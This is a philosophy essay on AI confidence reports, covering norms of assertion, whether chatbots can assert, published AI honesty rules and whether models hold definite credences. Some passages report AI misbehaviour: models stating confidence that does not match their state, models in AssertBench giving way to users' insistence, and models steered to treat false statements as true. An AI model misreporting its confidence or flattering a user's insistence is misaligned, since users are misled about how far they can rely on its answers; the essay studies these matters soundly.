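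Expressivists can say that two people disagree when nobody could coherently have both of their credences. On Moss's view, the two contents are incompatible because no probability assignment gives Station A both 0.7 and 0.2. She also imagines two demigods who believe exactly the same ordinary propositions but have different credences about rain. They still seem to disagree. Buchanan and Dogramaci reply that this begs the question. They think a credence just is a belief about evidential probability, so demigods with different credences would have different beliefs.

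Their own version of the evidence reading avoids the problem in another way. Two children in different time zones may both believe that it is noon. Whether each is right depends on the child's time zone, even if neither has any beliefs about time zones. Buchanan and Dogramaci think that the truth of a belief about probability similarly depends on a body of evidence, even though the belief is not about evidence. The relevant evidence is that of whoever is assessing the belief, an idea they take from MacFarlane. The user should therefore judge the model's 70% by everything she knows, including her memory of Station B. Nobody judging from a single body of evidence could count both figures as true.

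This explains the disagreement, but it makes the truth of a probability statement depend on who is assessing it. Anyone who finds the schedule should count "70% likely" as false, even if the figure was reasonable at the time. Whether the speaker should then take it back is a separate question.

### "If", "not" and "suppose"

Expressivists have to explain what "likely" does inside longer sentences. Someone who says "If it is likely that it was A, the catalogue should mention A" isn't expressing confidence that it was Station A. Older accounts often treated words like "likely" as a side comment on the rest of the statement. Swanson objects that these words interact with the rest of the sentence in systematic ways, so a theory of meaning has to cover them.

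Yalcin's solution is to give each sentence a condition that an assignment of probabilities can meet. The condition for "It is likely that it was A" is that Station A gets more than 0.5, and the condition for "It is not likely that it was A" is that it doesn't. To evaluate a sentence with an "if" clause, we adjust the assignment to fit the supposition and then check the rest of the sentence. A speaker expresses a credence only by stating the whole sentence, so the clause in "If it is likely that it was A, …" contributes only its condition.

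Descriptivists can handle "not" but have difficulty with supposing. It makes no sense to say "Suppose it was Station A and it probably wasn't Station A", but "Suppose it was Station A and I'm confident that it wasn't" only asks the listener to imagine that the speaker is wrong. If "probably" described the speaker's credence, the two requests should be equally easy to follow. The evidence reading does no better in its simple form, because "Suppose it was Station A and our evidence points to Station B" also makes sense. On Yalcin's account, supposing that it was Station A means using an assignment that gives Station A a probability of 1, which therefore can't give it less than a half. Buchanan and Dogramaci can say something similar, since they also let a supposition affect which probabilities are relevant.

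Probability statements also break a familiar rule of logic. Suppose a fair coin has landed either heads or tails, but nobody has looked at it. If it landed heads, it is not 50% likely that it landed heads, because it certainly did. If it landed tails, it is not 50% likely that it landed heads either. It seems to follow that heads is not 50% likely, which is absurd. The same reasoning would show that no model should ever call anything 70% likely. MacFarlane agrees with Moss that the argument needs the premise that the coin either certainly landed heads or certainly landed tails, which someone who hasn't looked shouldn't accept.

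Buchanan and Dogramaci give a similar puzzle about a man with two children, at least one of whom is a girl. The chance that both are girls is ⅓, because excluding two boys leaves three equally likely combinations, only one of which is two girls. But if the older child is a girl, the chance that both are girls is ½, and the same goes for the younger, so reasoning by cases would wrongly give ½. Everyone has to explain such examples, whatever they think "likely" means.

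Moss explains many of these patterns by attaching a hidden set of alternatives, supplied by context, to every "if", "or" and "probably". MacFarlane thinks this allows too many meanings. Suppose someone has rolled a fair die, and you say, "If it landed on 1, 2 or 3, it probably landed on an odd number." This sounds right, since two of those three numbers are odd. But if the hidden alternatives are the six faces, the statement should sound wrong, because one of the three numbers, 2, is even. MacFarlane finds that reading hard to hear even with prompting, and someone who objected that the die might have landed on 2 would seem to be quibbling.

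### "I am confident" is about someone

The examples with "suppose" show that "It is likely" and "I am confident" differ in meaning. Another sign is the sentence "I am 70% confident that it was A, but it is only 55% likely." If both halves described the speaker's credence, the sentence would contradict itself, but it could be true of an overconfident speaker. Expressivists can explain why it still sounds wrong. The speaker describes a credence of 0.7 while expressing one of 0.55, which makes the sentence Moorean, like "It is raining, but I don't believe it."

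Goldstein (2017) shows in *Triviality Results for Probabilistic Modals* that descriptivists can't fix this simply by insisting that believing something is probable always goes with having a high credence in it. Many theorists hold that the belief just is the high credence. Goldstein proves that this view is inconsistent with treating the meaning of "probably p" as an ordinary set of possible worlds. Buchanan and Dogramaci accept the link between belief and credence but reject that account of meaning.

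They also describe a meteorologist whose data make rain either very likely or very unlikely. She knows that a drug has disrupted her ability to interpret the data, so she adopts a credence of ½. She still thinks the data support a figure far from ½, so her credence isn't her opinion about the data. A language model that learned of its 55% record would be in a similar position. If it can have credences, it should presumably lower the one for Station A to 0.55, even if it would still name A in 70 of 100 runs. "I am 70% confident" would then misstate its credence, although the figure would still match its consistency.

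### Who left, and who probably left

So far "likely" and "probably" have been part of the speaker's claim, but "probably", like "I think", can also be a hedge. Benton and van Elswyk use two dialogues to show that its role depends on the question. Suppose someone asks "Who probably left the party?" and hears "Jane probably left the party." A natural objection is "That's false. It is highly improbable that Jane left." Here the probability is part of the content, and the speaker hasn't weakened their commitment to it. But if the question was "Who left the party?", someone can object to the same answer by saying "That's false. Only Jack left." The content is now that Jane left, and "probably" affects the force with which the speaker presents it.

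An expressivist may be able to explain both objections without positing two uses of "probably". Yalcin explores the idea that the information shared in a conversation includes probabilities. A speaker who says that Jane probably left could be proposing that this shared information make her departure more likely than not. A listener can reject the proposal by disputing the probability or by reporting that only Jack left. Even so, the distinction between content and force matters when we judge a model's replies.

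If a user asks "Which station was it?" and the model replies "It is 70% likely that it was A", the model is most naturally understood as offering Station A as its answer, with a hedge. A listener who knows that it was B can say that the answer is wrong. If the user asks "How likely is it that it was A?" and the model gives the same reply, it is offering a figure, and the obvious criticism is that the figure should be higher or lower. A number doesn't always work as a hedge, though. A model that answers the first question with "It is 30% likely that it was A" is hardly offering Station A as its answer.

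A grader needs to consider the question as well as the model's reply. A grader who asked which station the series started on can mark "70% likely A" wrong if it started on B. That mark would be unfair if the question was about the probability.

### What the speaker needs

These readings imply different norms. A speaker describing their own credence must describe it accurately, and a speaker describing the evidence must be right about what it supports. A speaker expressing a credence must have it to be sincere. This last norm is the counterpart of the belief norm, and even a very badly informed speaker can satisfy it.

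Moss's view allows a stricter rule, that a speaker should say something is 70% likely only if they know it is 70% likely. Greco, in *Review of Probabilistic Knowledge, by Sarah Moss*, traces the view to two apparent truisms, that people can say what they believe and that in good cases they know what they are talking about. If the contents of belief and assertion can be probabilistic, so can the things people know, and the knowledge norm applies to them without rewording.

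MacFarlane illustrates what this adds with Moss's rodeo example. The organisers know that 60% of the spectators climbed the fence to avoid paying. That justifies a credence of 0.6 that Elwood, an arbitrary spectator, climbed it. In a civil case the organisers need only show that their claim is more likely than not, yet it seems wrong to let them sue Elwood on this basis. Moss suggests they don't know that he is 60% likely to have climbed the fence, because they can't rule out that he is an exception to the crowd statistics.

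The model's 55% record is also a statistic about a group of questions. Suppose the group has 1,000 questions. For 500 of them, the training text contained a clear answer, and the model was right 90% of the time. For the other 500, the text contained almost nothing useful, and the model was right 20% of the time. If nobody can tell which kind the question about the series belongs to, 55% is a reasonable credence. But by Moss's reasoning about Elwood, the model may not know that it is 55% likely that the station was A. A safer report would be "On questions like this, I am right about 55% of the time."

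This can't mean that statistics never give probabilistic knowledge. According to MacFarlane, Moss thinks people can know that a lottery ticket is very unlikely to win. The difference may be that a ticket holder has no reason to think the ticket might be special, whereas the rodeo's organisers know that many spectators paid. It is hard to say how finely a developer would have to sort the questions before a model's record was more like the lottery than the rodeo.

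The knowledge rule also runs into trouble when the speaker learns more. If someone knows that a coin is 50% likely to have landed heads, then it is 50% likely, because nobody can know something false. When they look at the coin, they will become certain one way or the other. Before looking, they must regard that future belief as false, so they can't count it as knowledge. MacFarlane finds it hard to see how they could even regard it as justified. He would solve this by letting truth depend on who is assessing the statement and when, but Moss's book doesn't do so. A model that says "70% likely" from memory and then searches an archive could go through the same change within a minute.

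Buchanan and Dogramaci have a different complaint. If we ask Moss when the belief that rain is likely is true, she can only answer that it is true if and only if rain is likely. That answer doesn't much help someone who wants to check a model's figures. On an evidence reading, they at least know to compare the figure with the evidence.

### 70% and 55%

Suppose the model has a credence of 0.7 that it was Station A, and this credence stays the same after a developer puts the 55% record in the model's instructions. Suppose also that the record is the best evidence available to the model or the developer. The two replies then compare as follows.

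| If "likely" statements … | The speaker needs | "It is 70% likely" | "It is 55% likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| describe the speaker's credence | a true description of it | passes | fails |
| describe the evidence | evidence that supports the figure | fails | passes |
| describe objective chance | a true figure for the chance | fails | fails |
| voice a credence | that credence | passes | fails |
| have probabilistic content | knowledge of that content | fails | fails |

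So "It is 70% likely" can be honest on one reading and false on another. Neither reply meets the knowledge rule, because the model's credence doesn't fit the record and the model doesn't believe the figure that would fit it. If the model lowered its credence to 0.55, "It is 55% likely" would pass on every reading except objective chance and perhaps knowledge, since the question might still be an exception.

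"I am 70% confident" is still a statement about the speaker, so it must match the model's own confidence. But the arguments from disagreement and supposition count against reading "There is a 70% chance" the same way, so we should judge that statement by what the evidence supports, which here is 55%. A model that is 70% confident can therefore truthfully say so, even though it should not say that there is a 70% chance.

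The difference matters when developers correct a model's figures. Suppose they add software that replaces every "70%" with "55%" to match the model's record. The correction makes the display more accurate if it reads "There is a 55% chance it was A", but false if it reads "I am 55% confident it was A", because the software changed the number without changing the model.

Keeping the wording "I am 70% confident" wouldn't solve the problem either, because someone who asked which station showed the series will probably take 70% to be the chance that the answer is right.

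## Whether norms made for human speakers bind AI systems

Many philosophers reject the assumption, made in the comparison of replies so far, that the model is a speaker that can keep or break a rule. On their view, a chatbot doesn't assert that the series started on Station A, just as a station clock doesn't assert that it is 5.30. If they are right, the knowledge norm and its rivals may apply only to people.

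### The thermometer with a feedback button

Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue in *AI assertion* that a speaker must meet two requirements to be capable of assertion. Its outputs must have a descriptive function (roughly, the function of being true or informative), and the agents it deals with must be able to sanction it. A language model trained only to predict text fails the first requirement. A model trained further for correctness may meet it, but Butlin and Viebahn think that nobody can sanction such a model.

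Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, set out the three conditions that Butlin and Viebahn place on being sanctionable:

- listeners keep track of how credible the speaker is;
- the speaker is sensitive to the fact that they do;
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and some chatbots may be sensitive to this, since human ratings during training shape what they say. But Butlin and Viebahn think a system probably has to be conscious or care about something for anything to be bad for it, and they see little reason to think current chatbots meet either condition.

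To show why this last condition matters, they imagine a thermometer with a button that people press when a reading is wrong. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People track the thermometer's credibility and it responds, but it seems implausible that the device asserts anything or that anyone can sanction it.

The thermometer example shows that keeping track and responding aren't enough, but it is less clear that the missing ingredient is having something to lose. The thermometer also can't explain a reading or take one back. And some people have nothing to lose by saying something false. A man who is emigrating in the morning may not care whether a stranger at the bus stop ever believes him again, but if he tells her that the last bus has gone, he has still asserted it. Butlin and Viebahn could answer that he is still the kind of being that others can sanction.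 That seems right, but it does little to explain why she can rely on him tonight.

Chatbots do produce outward signs of minding when they get something wrong. *Beyond bullshit* quotes an exchange in which a user began by complaining to Microsoft Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130. Before the user had said what the question was, Copilot replied that it was really sorry and that the user's trust was important to it.

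### Understanding, belief and respect

Williams and Bayne take more seriously the idea that chatbots can make assertions. Chatbots appear to switch between answering, asking, warning and pretending, and a false answer worries people in a way that a false sentence in a story doesn't. Unlike a clock or a recorded message, chatbots can also defend a claim, explain it and withdraw it.

They also describe four objections. The first is that asserting requires understanding, and a system that has dealt only with text may know how words go together without grasping what they are about. The second is that asserting requires attitudes. Liars assert things they don't believe, but a speaker must arguably be able to believe or disbelieve what they say, and must intend to speak. If ants happened to spell out "N'djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand, they would not have asserted anything. The third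 is that asserting requires mentalizing, the ability to think about other minds, because on Paul Grice's influential account speakers intend their listeners to form a belief partly by recognising that very intention. The fourth is about norms, and Butlin and Viebahn's argument is one version of it.

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, thinks that arguments from belief and intention prove too little. Someone impressed by chatbots could concede that chatbots have neither and call what they do "quasi-assertion". Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller illustrate the point with an airport loudspeaker announcement. Passengers learn the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes it, so denying that the computer asserted anything may be only a choice of words.

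Almotahari argues that people normally pass on knowledge by cooperating, and that cooperative speakers have what he calls discursive respect. They are disposed to take proper account of their listener's goal in the conversation and to act accordingly. He holds that present models are incapable of this and therefore of cooperative speech. On his view, asserting requires the ability to pass on knowledge as people do in the best cases, which requires the ability to cooperate, so present models can't assert. He also argues that calling what models do "quasi-assertion" doesn't solve the problem, because if quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, models can't do it either, and if it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge from ours.

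The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that models lack respect for us. Almotahari defends this claim by appealing to reciprocity. In a joint undertaking, someone who benefits from your respect without returning it is "mooching" off you, so if models respected us, we would owe them respect in return. He thinks we don't owe them respect, and infers that they have none for us. But anyone who is unsure whether a model has respect for us should be equally unsure whether we owe it any. The respect in question, a disposition to take the user's goal into account and answer accordingly, also sounds much like what developers train for. Almotahari holds that real respect brings a moral standing that no current model has. That may be true, but then the argument rests on a judgment about the moral standing of machines, and someone who doesn't already share that judgment has little reason to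 accept the conclusion.

### Proxies, props and toddlers

Some philosophers try to explain why chatbots seem to assert things without granting that they do. Philip Nickel compared machine speech to the request an eight-year-old girl makes when her father sends her to the shop for a bag of flour. The girl does the talking, but the request is her father's. In a proxy assertion, one speaker asserts something on behalf of another, who is responsible for it. On this model, a company could assert things through a chatbot that understood nothing.

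Williams and Bayne object that the father knew what he wanted, whereas nobody at the company decided to tell anyone that the series started on Station A. The account works better when an organisation endorses the outputs in advance, as in Green and Michel's example of a police department whose system issues traffic fines. But this version of the account doesn't cover the general-purpose chatbots that prompted the question.

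They take a further objection from Butlin and Viebahn. Someone who reads out another person's script is only a conduit, but advanced chatbots seem to be more than that. A spokesman who chooses his own words makes assertions about what the person he speaks for believes. He therefore needs understanding and attitudes, and others can sanction him if he gets it wrong. If a chatbot were a proxy of that kind, all the original objections would apply again. It would also keep making false claims about its developer, which presumably has no opinion about the television station.

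A company can still be answerable for a sentence that nobody there considered. If a railway's chatbot tells a passenger that her ticket is refundable, she can reasonably expect a refund. American courts may take a similar approach to defamation by chatbots. Because an algorithm can't form the intent that liability requires, they may ask whether the company was reckless in designing, training or deploying the model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies*. A court can answer that question without deciding whether the company asserted anything.

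Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains how people can learn from chatbots without assuming that chatbots are really speakers. On most theories of meaning, he argues, a chatbot's sentences are literally meaningless, because it has no intention to communicate and follows no conventions. Yet someone who asks Siri for the capital of Burkina Faso and hears "Ouagadougou" learns something. Mallory argues that users play a game of make-believe in which the chatbot is a character who talks, and that make-believe can teach us about real things. If you hear that Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, you can find out where the town is by imagining Italy as a boot. Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she talked to ELIZA, his early program that imitated a psychotherapist. Weizenbaum thought such users were deluded, but on Mallory's view she may just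 have been playing make-believe.

Williams and Bayne object that this view treats chatbots as merely better props than calculators, when chatbots are in substance closer to human speakers. A second problem is that users stop pretending when they act on an answer. The woman who prints "It was A" in her exhibition catalogue means it, and if the answer is wrong she has a real complaint. Mallory compares chatbots with scientific instruments to explain how people learn from them, but people expect instruments to be accurate.

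Williams and Bayne prefer to call chatbots proto-asserters. If you ask a toddler what she did today, she may say "Zoo!", and it is hard to tell whether she has asserted that she went to the zoo. She understands some of what she says, has some idea of what her listener knows and responds to some corrections. Williams and Bayne think that children move gradually from non-assertion to assertion, as they do from crawling to walking, and that chatbots are also somewhere in between.

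On this view, each objection shows only that chatbots have a capacity in part. Blind people have a partial grasp of "red", so a system without eyes may have one too. In two language models from the LLaMA family, Marks and Tegmark found patterns of internal activity that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting this activity in one direction or the other, they could make the models treat false statements as true or true statements as false. That is at least somewhat like belief. The evidence on mentalizing was weaker because models' success on mentalizing tasks was brittle, but those studies tested models from 2024 or earlier. Chatbots also meet two of the three conditions for being sanctionable, which looks like partial success too. The self-calibrating thermometer meets the same two conditions but has almost none of the other features.

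Green and Michel deny that anything can be a speech act to some degree, because promising and asserting are all-or-nothing. That is hard to believe of toddlers, who are still learning to assert. But calling chatbots proto-asserters, meaning that their capacity to assert is only partly developed, doesn't tell us what to require of them. When a toddler calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, her parents correct her without blaming her, and nobody relies on her for facts about animals. People do rely on chatbots, so their partial capacity to assert doesn't justify holding them to a weaker standard.

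In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) suspect that current accounts of assertion are too anthropocentric, and expect a more abstract notion of saying to fit machines. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary neural network that gives a woman named Lucie a credit score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage without any human considering her case. Williams and Bayne reply, fairly, that Cappelen and Dever neither develop this more abstract theory nor show that it would improve on existing ones. Still, the charge of anthropocentrism has some force against the condition that losing credibility must be bad for the speaker, since that condition could just reflect what keeps people honest.

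### A clock that asserts nothing

Even if chatbots can't assert anything, their outputs may still have to meet some standard. A stopped station clock asserts nothing, but the railway should still repair it or cover its face. Likewise, Lucie can complain that her SmartCredit score of 550 is wrong, whether or not SmartCredit said anything.

A stronger claim is that AI outputs should meet the same standard as human assertions. One argument for this is that people can't check most of what they hear, so they benefit from a practice in which flat statements usually come from someone who knows. Some philosophers hold that the purpose of assertion is to produce true beliefs in listeners. If the norm exists to serve listeners, then anything that serves the same purpose for them should meet it too. In Freiman and Miller's version of this idea, a machine's output counts as "quasi-testimony" only if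 it conforms to a norm that depends on, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in the same context.

The argument from listeners' interests extends some norms to AI systems more easily than others. The truth norm can apply to a system with no mind, and so can the demand for good grounds, at least if reliability can count as grounds. The belief norm can't, because such a system has no beliefs, and neither can the knowledge norm if knowing requires believing. Listeners' interests therefore mainly support standards for how an assertion relates to the world, rather than to the speaker's beliefs.

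An obvious objection is that the human norm works only because of reputation and blame. People take care over flat statements partly because others remember who misled them. An anonymous note at a bus stop saying that the last bus has gone is less trustworthy than the same words from a neighbour who will see you tomorrow. If nothing happens to a chatbot when it misleads someone, its flat statements may not deserve as much trust as a neighbour's.

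Wrong answers can have consequences, though not for the chatbot. Developers can penalise them in training, and customers can go elsewhere. But while a neighbour can lose your trust over one falsehood, a company's reputation depends on how its model performs over a huge number of answers. That reputation can survive many confident mistakes about television if the model is good at programming. The user who got the wrong station has almost no way to hold anyone accountable for that answer.

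So users shouldn't assume that the human norm already works for chatbots. But this is hardly a reason to hold chatbots to a lower standard. If blame does less to keep their flat statements reliable, we need to measure that reliability more. Almotahari suggests that chatbots could pass on knowledge as reliable clocks do, by indicating things rather than by telling people. In that case, "It was A" is arguably a poor way to present an answer, because it sounds as if someone is vouching for it.

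### The rules that OpenAI and Anthropic write

Companies that build chatbots write rules for them without settling whether chatbots assert. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another, care, includes following relevant social and professional norms. OpenAI is therefore asking its models to follow some human norms whether or not those norms would otherwise apply to them.

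The honesty rule is closest to van Elswyk's norm that speakers should signal only the epistemic position they are in. If a flat statement signals knowledge, a model that says "It was A" without knowing it is untruthful about what it knows, even if the series did start at A.

OpenAI's first Model Spec, from May 2024, was closer to a truth norm. It ranked a confident right answer first, followed by a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. This ranking depends on the facts, not on the model's state. It also doesn't determine when to hedge, because different scores that fit the ranking can favor different answers. If the five outcomes score 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and a model is right 55% of the time on such questions, "It was A" averages 2.2 points, "Probably A" 2.1 and "I don't know" 2, so the confident answer is best. If a confident wrong answer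 loses 4 points instead, the confident answer averages only 0.4 and "Probably A" is best. The confident answer then beats the hedged one only if the model is right more than five times in six.

Anthropic has written a constitution for its model Claude. It announced the current version in January 2026 in *Claude's new constitution*, which describes the document as a crucial part of training but acknowledges that Claude might not always live up to it. Under this version, Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and convey exactly as much confidence as it has. This is the belief norm with a belief-relative standard for confidence. But Claude's uncertainty should also fit the evidence, so a firm belief without good grounds wouldn't be enough for a confident assertion. The rule covers only sincere assertions, so Claude isn't lying when it writes a one-sided essay at a user's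 request.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes Claude in terms normally reserved for humans, such as "wisdom", partly because Anthropic expects Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts learned from human text. Human norms of assertion might also carry over through this training. If people mostly make unqualified statements when they know something, a model trained on their writing may follow that norm more easily than one invented for machines. However, the training text also includes rumours, boasts and advertisements, which often break the norm.

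Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts OpenAI's rules of action with Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue. A rule about outputs can apply to something that isn't a speaker. For example, a factory can set tolerances for its gauges. Honesty as a virtue seems to require something like beliefs and intentions, so Anthropic's approach depends more on Claude resembling a speaker.

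### What would show that the norms carry over

Experiments can test some of the factual claims that the arguments rely on, but they cannot show whether the concept of assertion includes being open to sanctions.

The argument from listeners depends on how people understand a machine's unqualified statements. Researchers could show participants the sentence "It was A" and attribute it to a colleague, a chatbot or a printed television guide. They could then ask how sure the participants are that it is true, whether "How do you know?" would be a fair question, and whom they would criticise if it were false. If people treat the chatbot's sentence like the colleague's, a chatbot misleads them when it states a guess without qualification, regardless of its internal states. If they treat it like the guide's, a published error rate may give them most of what they need.

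It also matters whether models are firmer about what they know. *AssertBench* (2025) tested whether models keep to their verdict on a factual claim when a user insists that it is true or that it is false. Most of the models, with Claude 3.5 Haiku an exception, were firmer about facts they had misjudged when asked neutrally than about facts they had got right. A speaker who followed the knowledge norm would show the opposite pattern. But in most models, higher initial confidence predicted firmer answers, roughly as one would expect from a speaker who followed the belief norm and had some badly mistaken beliefs. The models included GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, which are now old, so the test is worth repeating.

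Interventions like Marks and Tegmark's could provide better evidence about belief. Suppose shifting a model's internal activity changed its answer to the television question, but had no effect when a character in a story said "It was Station A". The model's answers would then depend on a belief-like state roughly as sincere assertions depend on belief, which would strengthen the case for applying the belief norm.

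Researchers could also test sensitivity to credibility by telling a model that most of its recent answers about television were wrong, then checking whether it hedges its next answer about television but not its answers about chemistry. That result would help to show that the model responds to its own reputation. It wouldn't show that a bad reputation is bad for the model, which is the condition that Butlin and Viebahn think chatbots fail. Apologies like Copilot's are poor evidence that a model meets this condition, because a model that had learned from human apologies would produce them whether or not it cared.

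## Whether there is a definite credence to report

The comparisons so far have treated the model's 70 matching answers in 100 as a credence of 0.7. But those answers may not show how confident the model is, or even that it has any degree of confidence. Belief-relative standards require a report to match the model's credence, so no report can meet them if the model doesn't have one.

### What researchers mean by a model's confidence

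Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, defend three claims about the credences that researchers attribute to models. The first, a semantic claim, is that researchers mean these attributions literally. They don't seem to be using "the model is 70% confident" as shorthand for the probabilities it gives to possible next words, because they also attribute confidence about who directed a film, which isn't a claim about words. Nor do they seem to mean only that someone has extracted a useful figure from the model. Many say that they want models to be honest about their own state, and warn that a model could produce well-calibrated figures just by imitating a well-calibrated person, which makes little sense as a warning unless they think a model can have real confidence of its own.

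Keeling and Street's metaphysical claim is that such credences plausibly exist, but the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might explain how a model can find its way around a simulated environment and then describe it, but so might statistical patterns in language. Keeling and Street argue that internal activity that tracks whether a statement is true might not be belief-like, and that even a belief-like state need not come in degrees. The second point matters more for confidence reports, because a model might represent "It was A" as true without having any degree of confidence for "70%" to match.

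Their epistemic claim is that even if models have credences, current techniques may not track them. For example, the results of repeated sampling depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how evenly the model spreads its choices. Suppose each station's name is a single unit of text, and at the standard temperature of 1 the model picks Station A 70% of the time, B 20% and C 10%. It will then pick A about 91% of the time at a temperature of 0.5, and about 52% at 2. Yet changing the temperature presumably doesn't change the model's credence. Keeling and Street allow that the temperature used in training is a reasonable choice, but nobody has explained why an answer's frequency should equal the model's confidence in it even at that setting. So a model that names A in 70 runs of 100 and says "I am 70% confident" could still be misreporting its state.

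They also think a single stated figure is unreliable because the model picks it partly at random. This seems too strong, since a thermometer with some random error can still be useful. Newer evidence suggests that stated figures can also be informative despite their randomness.

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treated every response as a noisy sign of one hidden degree of belief. They gave models 500 cases of each of three kinds: patients who might have kidney disease, games in which one player is secretly a werewolf, and social science experiments whose results the model had to predict. For each case they asked for 16 responses, including a probability and thirteen yes-or-no decisions, some of them bets. If a model has a degree of belief about a case, one number should be enough to predict all 16. For highly capable models, a number inferred from some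 responses could rank cases correctly on the others about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In the best models, the stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the other responses combined. Weaker models' responses were much less consistent with one another. This agrees with *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025), which found that the models of the time lacked coherent probabilistic beliefs.

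This answers part of the epistemic worry, at least for the strongest models and for questions like these, but it doesn't settle the metaphysical one. Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough, so they can take the result as direct evidence of belief. But Keeling and Street had in mind mental states that cause behaviour, and Smolin and Wilder accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models believe anything. The sceptic should be careful, though, not to ask more of models than of people. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts how an audience member objected to the word "beliefs" for language models, and the speaker replied that people's beliefs aren't clear or consistent either.

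### A set of probabilities instead of one

Even a speaker who plainly has opinions may have no exact credence. Adam Elga gives the example of a stranger who takes a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and another tube of toothpaste out of a bag. If we ask how likely the next object is to be toothpaste, 54% seems no better an answer than 18% or 91%.

Many philosophers represent such a state by a set of probability functions, each of which assigns a single number to every proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) compares the set to a committee whose members each have exact opinions. If *P* is the set, the credence in Station A is {*p*(A) : *p* ∈ *P*}, meaning all the numbers that members give to A, which might run from 0.55 to 0.80. The set contains more information than the range. For example, any member who gives A 0.6 must give "not A" 0.4,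 which one couldn't tell from the ranges for A and "not A" alone.

James Joyce's argument for imprecise credences starts from differences in how much evidence a speaker has. If you have seen a coin land heads on about half of a hundred tosses, your credence that it will land heads next time should be about 0.5. If you also gave 0.5 to a second coin that you know nothing about, and that may be heavily biased, the number would hide the difference in your evidence, even though nothing favours either side. Joyce would give the first coin 0.5 and the second the whole range from 0 to 1. Defenders of precise credences reply that the difference appears in how you respond to new evidence, since one more toss should hardly change your credence about the first coin. Carr (2019) also defends precise credences, and explains the difference by uncertainty about what the evidence supports.

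Neither reply explains why people prefer to bet when they know the odds. Levi's *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment* (1985) discusses Daniel Ellsberg's example of an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, which suggests that they find red more likely. But they would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests the opposite. No single probability function fits both choices. Levi thinks both are reasonable, because the evidence permits any probability for black from 0 to ⅔.

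Levi also warns against confusing indeterminate credence with ignorance of one's own mind. On what he calls the black box reading, a set of functions lists hypotheses about a speaker's single, unknown credence. On the reading he prefers, the speaker's state itself permits several functions, and even a superhuman reasoner with perfect self-knowledge might be in such a state. If the black box reading is correct, there is one right figure for a confidence report to give, though the speaker may not know which.

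### Elga's bets and White's coin

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, argues that perfectly rational people never have imprecise credences. He imagines two bets on rain, offered one after the other. Bet A loses $10 if it rains and wins $15 if it doesn't. Bet B wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it doesn't. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5, so it would be foolish to refuse both. With an exact credence you would never refuse both, because A is attractive if your credence in rain is below 0.6 and B is attractive if it is above 0.4. But if your credence runs from 0.1 to 0.8, each bet looks good at some probabilities in that range and bad at others, so it seems permissible to refuse A and then refuse B.

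You could avoid this by betting according to the midpoint of your range, 0.45. Elga thinks this defeats the purpose of having a range. If your evidence is too thin to make 0.45 the right credence, it is hard to see how it could make $45 exactly the right price for a ticket that pays $100 if it rains.

Chandler replies in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* that some imprecise theories can satisfy a slightly weaker version of Elga's principle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Elga has since acknowledged that at least one decision rule forbids refusing both bets. Others think refusing both can be reasonable. Roberts (2013) argues in *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* that Elga's argument fails if imprecise credence is a kind of vagueness, like that of "tall".

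Roger White objects to how credence ranges change when you learn something. Suppose someone writes "It was Station A" on one side of a fair coin and "It wasn't Station A" on the other, making sure that the true sentence is on the heads side. They paint over the heads and tails markings and toss the coin, and it lands with "It was Station A" facing up. It has therefore landed heads if and only if the series started on Station A, so your credence in heads should now equal your credence in Station A. If you have no idea about the station and your range is 0 to 1, your credence in heads widens from exactly 0.5 to the same uninformative range. The same would have happened if the other side had come up, and White finds it absurd that looking at the coin could have this effect.

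Defenders of imprecise credences answer that each member of the committee has reasoned correctly. Several people with different exact credences about the station would come to disagree about heads if they saw the coin land, and none of them would have made a mistake. This reply is fairly convincing, but it is still odd to know in advance that looking will leave you with a less definite opinion.

Both objections have a more basic limit when applied to AI confidence reports, because they concern what credences a rational agent should have, and a language model need not be rational. Even if Elga is right, a model might still have an imprecise credence and be open to criticism for it. Honesty would then require the model to report the credence it has rather than the one it ought to have.

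### Answers that fit anything from 0.55 to 0.80

Keeling and Street point out that models give different probabilities when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Suppose this happens with the television question. Asked "Which station first showed the series?", the model says "Station A" in 70 of 100 runs. Asked "On which channel did the series begin?", it says so in 55, and asked "Where did the series premiere?", in 80. Suppose that its other behaviour is no more definite, so that everything it does fits any credence from 0.55 to 0.80. (The lower figure matches its 55% record only by coincidence.)

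The model might still have a single credence, say 0.72, that testers can't determine, as on the black box reading. "72%" would then be an honest report even if nobody could check it.

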